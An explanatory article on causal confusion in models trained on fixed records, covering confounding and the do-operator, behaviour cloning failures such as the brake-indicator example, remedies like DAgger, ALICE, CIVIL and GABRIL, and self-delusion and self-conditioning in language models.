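# Causal confusion in models trained on fixed data, and whether it sets a lasting limit

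## Predicting, acting and learning from a fixed record

Causal confusion occurs when a machine-learning model relies on something that merely accompanies an outcome as if it caused that outcome. Models that learn from a fixed record of what others did are especially prone to this fault, because such a record shows which things occurred together but often not why. The fault can stay hidden while the model only predicts. It becomes apparent when someone acts on the predictions or lets the model act by itself, because an action can break the pattern the predictions relied on.

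The problem is older than machine learning, but large language models have made it more important. Developers train these models mostly on existing text, then deploy them to write code, operate software and advise people. Researchers disagree about whether this training leaves a defect that more of the same data cannot remove. Their disagreement starts from the statistical distinction between seeing and doing.

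### Seeing and doing

Suppose a person tends both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream on sunny days. A diary records the person's clothes and purchases but not the weather. Let Z = 1 for a sunny day, X = 1 for a day in shorts and Y = 1 for a day with ice cream. In this made-up example, half of all days are sunny. The person wears shorts with probability 0.8 on sunny days and 0.1 on other days. They buy ice cream with probability 0.9 on sunny days and 0.25 on other days, regardless of what they are wearing.

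Over 2,000 days, the diary will then contain about 900 days with shorts, 800 of them sunny. The person buys ice cream on 720 of those sunny days and on 25 of the other 100, which makes 745 out of 900, or 83%. Only 200 of the 1,100 days without shorts are sunny. The person buys ice cream on 180 of those and on 225 of the other 900, which makes 405 out of 1,100, or 37%. The clothes recorded in the diary therefore help predict whether the person bought ice cream.

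Suppose an ice cream seller reads the two percentages and gives the person shorts to wear every day. The person still buys ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of the others, so the overall rate is 57.5%. The rate would also have been 57.5% if the seller had hidden every pair of shorts. Changing the shorts therefore has no effect on sales, even though the two percentages in the diary differ by 46 points. The 83% is an accurate measure of how often the person buys ice cream on days when they wear shorts, but the seller needed to know how ice cream buying would change if somebody changed what the person wore.

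A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows how the two questions differ. This one has an arrow from sun to shorts and another from sun to ice cream, but none between shorts and ice cream. Sun is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into the variable. When the seller decides about the shorts, the arrow from sun to shorts is deleted, which removes the only connection between shorts and ice cream.

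The usual notation for an intervention is do(X = x), which Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, takes from his own work of 1995. It allows the two questions to stand side by side:

Seeing: P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) · P(Z=z | X=x)

Doing: P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

The second line is the adjustment formula. Both lines average the same ice cream probabilities over sunny and dull days, but with different weights. Seeing shorts is evidence of sun. Of the 900 days in shorts, 800 are sunny, so sunny days get a weight of 0.89 and the sum is 0.83. Making someone wear shorts tells us nothing about the weather, so sunny days keep their ordinary weight of 0.5 and the sum is 0.575. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the formula from the fact that an intervention on X changes neither how often Z takes each of its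 values nor how Y responds to X and Z together.

If the diary had a column for the weather, the difficulty would largely go away. The rate is 90% on sunny days and 25% on other days, with or without shorts, so a reader who compares days with the same weather finds that shorts have no effect. But the diary has to include the right column, and the reader has to know which one it is. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate the second requirement with a drug trial. When the third variable is the patients' gender, which affects who takes the drug, adjusting for it gives a recovery rate of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, although the pooled figures suggest that the drug does harm. When the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug itself changes, the same adjustment gives a wrong answer and the pooled figures are correct. The analyst therefore has to know whether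 the third variable affects who takes the drug or is affected by it, and the table doesn't contain that information.

Pearl argues that a probability distribution does not determine how it would change if someone intervened. Every causal conclusion from observational data therefore depends on at least one assumption that those data cannot test. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an initial guess about a quantity affects the conclusion less as data accumulate, but Pearl notes that a causal assumption continues to affect it however large the sample becomes. This matters for models that learn from enormous data sets. Pearl's claim about interventions applies only to observational data, not to experiments.

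### What a learner optimises, and on which data

The standard method in machine learning, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss over all the training data pooled together, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. Applied to the diary, ERM selects the model that makes the seller's mistake. Under the logarithmic loss common in language modelling, a model that outputs 0.83 on days with shorts and 0.37 on days without has an average loss of about 0.57. A model that outputs 0.575 every day, the right figure for the seller's purposes, has a higher loss of about 0.68. ERM is therefore working as designed when it selects a model that relies on the correlation. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, call such reliance "a feature, not a bug", since a model that ignored a useful correlation would waste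 information. They also give an example from image recognition. Photographs of birds tend to include branches, so classifiers come to use the branches and are more likely to mislabel the same object against a different background.

How the data were collected matters as much as the loss. Passive, or offline, training uses a fixed data set that the model's own behaviour does not influence. Online training uses data collected while the model acts, and shaped by its actions. If a learner tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to hand out shorts, its diary would soon show 57.5% in both groups, and plain ERM on that diary would give the seller good advice. This works because the coin makes handing out shorts independent of the weather. A learner that handed out shorts only in fine weather would also be acting, but it would recreate the old correlation in its own data.

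A fixed record may describe thousands of interventions by other people, such as clinical trials or a mechanic's attempts to start an engine, even though a passive learner chose none of them. Pearl's argument applies fully to a record of things that nobody manipulated, but less strongly when the record includes many reports of manipulations. Much of the later dispute is about how much a model can learn from such reports.

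Some vocabulary for changing conditions comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), a paper on training with data from several sources. A domain is a set of conditions under which data are collected, such as one hospital or one city, and has its own distribution. A domain label identifies the domain an example comes from. ERM pools all the data and does not use these labels. Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between input and output, P(Y|X), stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X).

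The seller's campaign produces both kinds of shift. The share of days with shorts rises from 45% to 100%, which changes the inputs, and the rate of ice cream on those days falls from 83% to 57.5%, which changes the relation between shorts and ice cream. A move to a cloudier climate would also change that relation for a model without sunshine among its inputs, but here the seller made the prediction wrong just by acting on it. Good performance across many domains therefore does not show that a model is fit for making decisions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that a predictor that holds up across domains may still use relationships that are not causal, whereas choosing an intervention requires a causal model.

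### From predicting text to acting

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally at large scale, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. For a language model, the first stage of training, called pretraining, typically consists of predicting the next word from the words before it. The text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Other people wrote the text for their own reasons, and the model's wrong guesses during training don't change the corpus or the world it describes. Next-word prediction on such a corpus is therefore passive training, and it is also ERM when the loss is averaged over the pooled text.

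Language-model pretraining closely resembles behaviour cloning, an older technique in robotics and control. In behaviour cloning, a model learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by supervised prediction of an expert's recorded actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, describe it as passively learning to maximise the probability of those actions. The same description fits pretraining, with words in place of actions such as steering movements.

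The same model can be used to predict or to act. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) consider a model of the exchanges between an expert and the expert's surroundings, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far. Someone watching the expert can use these probabilities as forecasts, and someone who wants to replace the expert can draw an action from them and carry it out. They conclude that the general conditions that make the first use sound are not enough for the second, which needs further assumptions. The expert's action reflected whatever the expert knew, including things absent from the record, whereas an action drawn from the model is an intervention and carries no information about those things.

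Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well, although the two treatments work equally well. In the records, cheap treatment is therefore associated with good outcomes. Suppose a language model learns from records like these that contain little information about how ill each patient was. It will accurately predict that a good outcome is likely to follow a cheap prescription. Now suppose a clinic asks the model which treatment to give and follows its reply. The model's output now determines the treatment, as the patient's health did in the records, so the old association is no longer a reliable guide to what the treatment will do. If the expensive treatment were better for severe cases, recommending the cheap one could hurt people. If an agent placed the order itself, humans would also lose their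 last chance to notice the mistake.

An agent can act in the world without being trained online, because its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned, can come entirely from passive data. An agent that runs code gets feedback from the world when it sees whether the code fails. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this feedback arrives mostly as text in the model's context, the material it has before it while working. The feedback changes the weights only if developers later train the model on the agent's records.

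After pretraining, developers commonly add a stage in which people rate the model's own outputs, and use the ratings to train it further. This stage is online in the sense used here. Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the vast majority of learning still took place in the passive phase. That share may well have fallen since, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes language models as primarily pretrained on large bodies of text. It also cautions that this pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions. Bommasani and colleagues warn that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects, which can include errors learned in pretraining.

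### Where opinions divide

One view is that the limit is lasting, because if confounders are missing from the record, more passive data will only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading average. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, arguing that passive text corpora capture P(Y|X) while an agent needs P(Y|do(X)). They favour models that take the action as an explicit input and predict the next state, but concede that these models may also learn spurious correlations if all their data are passive. In their experiment, reinforcement-learning agents won about 79% of games, compared with 11% for language models. This does little to settle the matter, because the reinforcement-learning agents had trained by playing and had direct access to the state of the game, so the gap cannot be attributed to passive data alone.

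Others hold that fixed data can teach a model enough about causes. Most people who know that the moon causes the tides learned it from a book or a teacher, and a text corpus contains many statements about causes, along with accounts of how people discovered them. Lampinen and colleagues accept that passive learning has inherent limits, but argue that a model can learn to run its own experiments from records of other people's, and can then discover new causes once it can act.

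The remaining view is that pretraining on a fixed record supplies most of what the model needs, and a comparatively short period of online training corrects the places where it mistook a correlate for a cause. The amount of online training required matters a good deal, because data from a model's own actions usually cost more to collect than existing text, and some mistakes made while collecting them have real consequences.

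## How a policy copied from demonstrations picks the wrong cause

Causal confusion is easy to see in behaviour cloning because every output of a cloned policy is an action. The policy can match an expert's recorded decisions almost perfectly and still do the task badly. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) attribute many of these failures to policies that treat an effect of the expert's behaviour as its cause. Their example is a car's brake indicator.

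### The brake indicator

Suppose two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. The first receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

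The light predicts braking so well because braking lasts for a while. The current image shows what the driver did a moment ago, and a driver who was braking then is usually still braking. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments and includes ten stops, each 20 moments long. A rule that repeats the last action is wrong only when a stop begins or ends, which happens 20 times, so its error is 2%. Suppose another rule, based on pedestrians and traffic lights, is wrong in 5% of moments, scattered at random. The repeating rule does better on the recording. But if it controls a car that is moving with the brake off, it never brakes, while the rule based on the road brakes at all ten stops, apart from a few lapses.

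Testing on recordings held out from training does not expose the problem. The same human drove in those recordings, so the light still reflects a competent driver's braking. Once the policy drives, the light reflects the policy's own last action. If the policy fails to brake, the light stays off, and so the policy fails to brake again.

The previous moment is the confounder. The earlier scene and the driver's earlier action influence both the light and the present state of the road, which determines what the driver does next. P(brake | light on) is therefore high. But switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake, so P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than the ordinary rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues model the change from the expert's driving to the policy's as an intervention on the inputs. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts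 the expert's response to every such intervention must have the right graph of which inputs the expert uses.

Training can teach a network to ignore a useless extra input, but the brake light lowers the training loss, as the shorts did in the diary, so the network learns to use it. Covering the dashboard helps because the network can then use only the road. Once conditions change, a policy with more information performs worse, which De Haan and colleagues regard as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

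### Making the previous action visible

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a counterpart of the brake light to five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the confounded version of each task, the input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number at a position unknown to the learner (MountainCar and Hopper) or as a small symbol drawn on the screen (the Atari games). In the comparison version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the Atari screens were left unchanged. The networks had the same architecture in both versions and learned from the same demonstrations.

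All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that did not receive the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that received it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action had the lower held-out loss but won fewer points when it played.

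The misleading clue in these experiments was planted on purpose. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues turn to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a history of the car's recent positions. This history is useful for driving, but it also reveals what the driver has just been doing. On held-out data, the policy with the history had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 0.834, compared with 0.989 for the policy without it. In driving tests, the policy with the history scored 145 for distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, while the other scored 269 and averaged 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, and Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion. Still, the policy with the history predicted better and drove worse, which is the pattern expected from causal confusion.

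### Choosing between candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues used the confounded MountainCar data to test a standard method for finding true causes from demonstrations. The method checks whether an input still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. Without accounting for these, the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the planted clue shared 0.654. After accounting for them, the three figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the method would have rejected the real causes along with the clue.

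It failed because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous state and action completely determine the present state, so the present state adds no information beyond them. Many real tasks also have inputs that are determined by earlier ones, such as a goal that stays the same throughout. The failure rules out one obvious analysis of passive data, but it doesn't show that every such analysis must fail.

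Their remedy starts with the fixed demonstrations and then adds a small amount of interaction. It assumes that the input consists of n separate factors, each of which may or may not cause the expert's action. This gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, each of which can be written as a list G of n ones and zeros.

The first stage uses only the recorded demonstrations to train a single network that acts as a different policy for each graph. For each training example, the procedure picks a graph at random and sets every input that the graph marks as a non-cause to zero. The network receives the resulting inputs and the graph, and learns to predict the expert's action. The policy for graph G is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. After training, the same network can drive with or without using the brake light, depending on which graph it receives.

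The second stage selects which of these policies to keep, in one of two ways. If trial runs are possible, the system picks a graph, runs the matching policy once on the task, and records the total reward. A linear regression over the runs then estimates how much each input contributes to the reward. In later runs, the system is more likely to pick graphs for which the regression predicts a higher reward, and it finally keeps the most probable graph.

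If an expert can answer questions, the system instead collects situations by running a mixture of the policies, and picks those on which the candidate policies disagree most. The expert says what to do in each, and the system uses the regression to find the graph whose policy agrees best with the answers. In the car example, the two drivers disagree when the light is on and the road is clear, so one answer about such a moment can be more informative than hours of ordinary driving.

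On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial runs brought the policy close to the performance of one that had never received the previous action. The chosen graph included the true causes and left out the previous action. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. On the Atari games, trial runs closed this gap in Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it in Enduro. Asking the expert questions did not help on these games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy will score.

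The remedy depends on inputs that separate cleanly into causes and non-causes. Images don't come in that form, so for the Atari games another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The true causes must also be somewhere in the input, and someone must supply either a reward or an expert. De Haan and colleagues validated the method only on these fairly simple tasks with planted clues. Even so, all the competing policies came from the fixed demonstrations, and interaction was needed only to choose among them.

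### Covariate shift as a rival diagnosis

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that cloned policies learn to rely on their own past actions, but they reject the causal explanation. They point out that the learner observes every relevant variable in the tasks de Haan and colleagues built. The cloned driver's camera shows the road as well as the light, unlike the ice cream seller's diary, which left out the weather. When every relevant variable is observed, P(action | do(state)) equals P(action | state), so there is no confounding in the strict sense. The expert would still respond to any given image in the same way, but the images now occur with different frequencies, which is covariate shift.

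On this account, a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data covering every situation would copy the expert correctly and ignore the light. Real policies fail because their data are limited or because the model cannot represent the expert exactly. This leaves some errors, which can be concentrated where they do the most harm. In the made-up recording, the repeating rule is wrong at only 2% of moments, but these include every moment when the driver had to start braking. Each wrong action then affects the next input, which can lead to further errors.

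The expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of decisions in a task. Let T be the number of decisions and ε the probability of a wrong decision in the situations the expert recorded. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number would be Tε. But one mistake may take the policy into a situation the expert never encountered, and every later decision may then be wrong as well. The first mistake can happen at any of the T decisions, with probability ε at each, and can lead to up to T wrong decisions, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 10.

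DAgger, an algorithm published by Ross and colleagues in 2011, limits this growth by letting the learner act during training. The expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The policy then trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats, so the policy learns to recover from its own mistakes. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The drawback is that the expert has to supply all these labels. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a policy without the clue.

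Spencer and colleagues argue that many problems do not require this much help. They divide imitation problems into three regimes, where C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the learner visits a situation to how often the expert did.

| Regime | Conditions | Error of plain cloning | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The model can represent the expert's policy exactly | Falls to zero with enough data | More demonstrations |
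| Goldilocks | The model cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach | Up to CuTε, and never more than T²ε | A simulator and the original demonstrations |
| Hard | The model cannot represent the expert exactly, and the expert never visits some of those situations | Up to T²ε | An interactive expert, as in DAgger |

In the Goldilocks regime, the error of plain cloning grows only in proportion to T, but C may be very large. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE to remove C. The simplest version runs the current policy in a simulator to measure how often it reaches each situation. ALICE then gives more weight to demonstrations of situations that the policy reaches more often than the expert did, retrains the policy and repeats the process. If a cloned driver kept braking on a clear road, for instance,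 training would concentrate on the few recorded moments when the light was on, the road had just cleared and the human released the brake. The expert answers no new questions, but the training is no longer passive, because the policy's own behaviour affects how the demonstrations are weighted.

Even an interactive expert is not enough for some tasks. If recovery from a mistake takes k steps, DAgger's error can grow as kTε, while the errors of plain cloning and ALICE return to T²ε. If recovery is impossible, as after a serious collision, Spencer and colleagues find that the error of every method can grow as T²ε, because knowing the right action helps little when no action can undo the damage.

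Spencer and colleagues trained plain cloned policies on 25 demonstrations in each of several standard control tasks, and most performed within the expert's normal range. Adding the previous action to the input made little difference in MountainCar (average reward −105 with it, −108 without). Rewards dropped from 5,349 to 4,451 for a simulated walking robot and from 3,353 to 2,920 for a four-legged one, but individual runs varied so widely that neither drop is conclusive. Spencer and colleagues say that stronger optimisation and different models also gave reasonable results in tasks where earlier papers had reported failures. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are so easy that they don't reproduce the failures engineers meet in practice. Because plain cloning already did well, the experiments also left little room for ALICE to show an improvement, so the case for it rests mainly on the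 proofs.

The MountainCar result weakens one of de Haan and colleagues' examples. But the comparison with and without the previous action covered no Atari games, and later evidence does show the effect in those games. For *GABRIL*, a 2025 paper on learning from experts' eye movements, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues trained cloned policies on human play in 15 Atari games, with and without the previous action on the screen. Plain cloning scored lower with the previous action in all 15 games, by about 30% on average. In Qbert, the score fell from 8,646 to 3,597. The effect is therefore not just a product of one laboratory's training set-up. These results do not refute Spencer and colleagues, who expect failures when data are limited and the model is imperfect.

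Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the brake indicator. The pedestrian is in the image, so enough recordings of the right kind would teach a flexible network to ignore the light. Until then, "causal confusion" is still a fair name for what the policy does, since it treats an effect of braking as a reason to brake. But the right recordings may not be available. They would have to include many moments when the light and the road suggest different actions, and situations that follow a mistake. A careful driver produces few of either, so another thousand hours of careful driving may help less than a few minutes of bad driving with an expert's corrections.

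### Adding the expert's reasons to the record

Sometimes nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes the right cause from the wrong one. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. "Reach for the cup" and "reach for the place beside the bowl" then fit every demonstration equally well. The paper also shows this for a linear model, where the learner looks for weights W that turn the inputs into the demonstrated actions. If some inputs depend exactly on others, there are non-zero weights V that produce zero on all the training inputs, so W + V fits the demonstrations as well as W does. When the bowl moves, V no longer produces zero, and an arm that learned W + V goes to the wrong place.

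Dai and colleagues conclude that the problem remains however many demonstrations the human gives. They state this for any correlation between inputs, but their algebra requires an exact dependence. Even a few demonstrations with the bowl somewhere else would distinguish the two policies, at least if the demonstrations were free of noise. The conclusion holds for exact dependence, and it suggests adding a different kind of information to the record.

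CIVIL has the teacher indicate what matters. Before the demonstration, the teacher attaches small printed markers to the relevant objects, and the robot's camera reads their positions. During the demonstration, the teacher says things like "pick up the cup". A separate vision model finds the named objects, and the software blacks out the rest of the image. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal representation must reproduce the markers' positions. Another network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech after training.

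In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot arm picking up a red block from the left or right side of a table, and the test also placed the block in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL picked it up from the middle almost every time, while each of the competing methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller at the familiar positions, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. Knowing the teacher's reasons may not explain the whole difference, because CIVIL also received extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the relevant objects and their positions but not with actions. These labels could help it locate a block in the middle of the table whether or not it had been confused before.

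GABRIL collects similar information with less effort from the expert, who just plays or drives while an eye tracker records where they look. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use these recordings to map the important regions of each image. They include the expert's gaze from shortly before and after each moment, because people remember what they have just looked at and often look early at what is about to matter. Training then penalises the network when its activity is concentrated elsewhere in the image, and the trained policy runs without an eye tracker.

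Averaged over the 15 Atari games, GABRIL scored 13.0% higher than plain cloning on the normal screens and 27.1% higher on the screens that displayed the previous action. In a driving simulator, the improvement was about 8% on both familiar and new routes. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares GABRIL's gain in Atari with the gains of other methods, so it is not an increase in score.

These gains are useful but leave much of the problem unsolved. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the misleading symbol on the screen still scored lower than plain cloning without it. The method also relies on experts looking at what matters, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge they don't always do. They add that gaze does not address the tendency to copy past actions when the clue is spread over time. An expert's gaze can lead the network away from a symbol in the corner of the screen, but if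 two successive frames show how the ball and paddle have moved, the network can infer the previous action from the same objects the expert was watching.

Experimenters can also separate causes from mere correlates by controlling how each demonstration begins. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) observe in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that later in a demonstration, almost everything is correlated because it has a shared past. There is much less shared past at the start. If the experimenter also chooses the starting state at random, that state can be related to what the expert does next only by influencing it, as with the coin toss for the shorts.

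For each feature of the first image, their algorithm tests whether some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's next few actions. If no part is, the algorithm hides the feature from the policy. The position of a pole the expert has to balance passes this test, because the experimenter set it and the expert reacts to it. A symbol for the previous action fails, because at the start it is unrelated to the state the experimenter chose.

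Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the algorithm will almost surely never hide a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert follows a fixed policy, responds within a known number of steps and uses only features that reflect the underlying state. It also assumes a technical condition on the probabilities. The learner also needs a record of the starting states and, as in the work of de Haan and colleagues, cleanly separated features.

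They tested the method on a pole-balancing task and on a two-jointed arm, each with a coloured sign for the previous action in the corner of the image. It clearly outperformed plain cloning on both. On the arm task it did slightly worse than a policy for which a person had covered the sign, probably because the features were not fully separate. The method needs no rewards and no further queries to the expert. Training can be entirely passive once the demonstrations are collected, although every run in the data now starts with a real experiment.

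Eye tracking, markers and random starting states help a learner choose among the things it can observe, but they cannot supply a cause that is missing from the input. For example, a human driver may brake because of a horn that the camera does not record, and masking the input will not reveal it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats such cases as a separate problem, in which the learner has to infer from the history what the expert knew.

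## How a sequence model mistakes its own actions for evidence

A driving policy trained on footage without sound can only guess when to brake for a horn. In the recordings, braking on a clear road was a sign that the driver had heard something. If the policy interprets its own braking the same way, it will go on to drive as if there had been a horn. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for this error, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about facts it cannot observe. They describe it for sequence models, which predict each item from the items before it and of which language models are the best known.

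### A prize, a frog and two boxes

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the player opens one. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box the player opens, and O what the player finds. The model learns from recordings of an expert who knew which box had the prize and always opened it. The recordings contain A and O, but not Θ.

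The model predicts this expert's games very well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = P(A=1 | Θ=1) · P(Θ=1) / Σ_θ P(A=1 | Θ=θ) · P(Θ=θ) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

Suppose the model plays the game itself by drawing an action from its own predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it draws box 1, the history contains A=1, just as it did when the expert opened that box, and the same calculation makes the model certain that the box holds the prize. It would have been equally certain after drawing box 2. Over many games, the model predicts a prize every time but finds one in only half of the games.

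The error comes from the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depended on the position of the prize. The model's choice did not depend on it at all. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's action as an intervention, which makes this factor the same for both positions, so that it cancels out:

P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) = P(Θ=1) = 0.5

The probability of finding the prize is then also 0.5, which is correct. An agent can still learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. For example, if the model finds a frog in box 1, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2.

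A few frogs may not be enough to correct the error. Ortega and colleagues show why, using a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This result is three times as likely if arm 3 is an ordinary arm, so the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any given other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. If the model counts its own pull as an expert's, it multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2. It then raises the probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to 33%, when it should lower it to 8%.

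Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of treating the model's actions. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it found the best arm in one run and mostly repeated a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the wrong arm 19 times and received five rewards. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. These six runs illustrate the calculation but are too few to show how often the problem occurs.

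Self-delusion requires a hidden confounder, which in the box game is the position of the prize. If the model can see the position, it learns nothing more about the prize from its own choice, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference is small when the observations nearly reveal the hidden fact, which they expect in many practical domains. Self-delusion is therefore a different fault from reliance on the brake indicator, which arose even though the camera showed everything that mattered.

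### From boxes to text

In a language model, words are both actions and observations, and Θ stands for whatever the writer knew or intended that the model cannot see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper. It doesn't know the answer, so it guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name an author have often looked at the paper, so the name they write is good evidence of who the author is. Once the model's own guess is in its context, the model treats it as the same kind of evidence and continues as if Maxwell were the author.

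This is an explanation of how hallucinations could grow, but neither Ortega and colleagues nor Douglas and colleagues tested it on a large language model. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said the menu is tacos.

Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. The experts always knew the full code, so they never needed a second try. The trained model had to guess the other five settings and found the code only about 16% of the time, but its predictions still reflected the experts' success. The gap between the predicted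 and the true chance of opening the lock was 1.39 on a scale where zero means no delusion. The gap shrank when the model trained further on its own attempts.

For large language models, the evidence is less direct. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with at least one false claim. When the false claims were presented separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had therefore often supported their answers with claims they could identify as false in isolation. Self-delusion would produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that the models copy human writing, in which people usually defend an answer they have given. A model could do this without treating its own answer as evidence.

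Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a dictionary supplied in the prompt, and added it to the total. The experimenters replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Because the experimenters set the history themselves, this is good evidence that errors in a model's past output cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) attributes the growth of hallucinations within a text to it.

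Self-conditioning differs somewhat from the error in the box game, though, because the prompt contained everything needed to work out the total. If there was a hidden variable, it was the kind of writer who had produced the transcript. A writer who has made many mistakes is likely to make another, so a good predictor of the next answer will predict a mistake. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which the model continues the pattern in its context as it would continue a set of examples.

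The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that do not reason first, which gives the second explanation some support.

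Treating an action as evidence about who is acting can also lead to bad choices when nothing about the task is hidden. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then has to play like a winner. It starts with a heart two times out of three, because a random player who starts with a diamond completes the set only a quarter of the time. But the model would have completed the set, because only two more diamonds can win after the first, so its first choice reflects the skill of the players in its data instead of its own.

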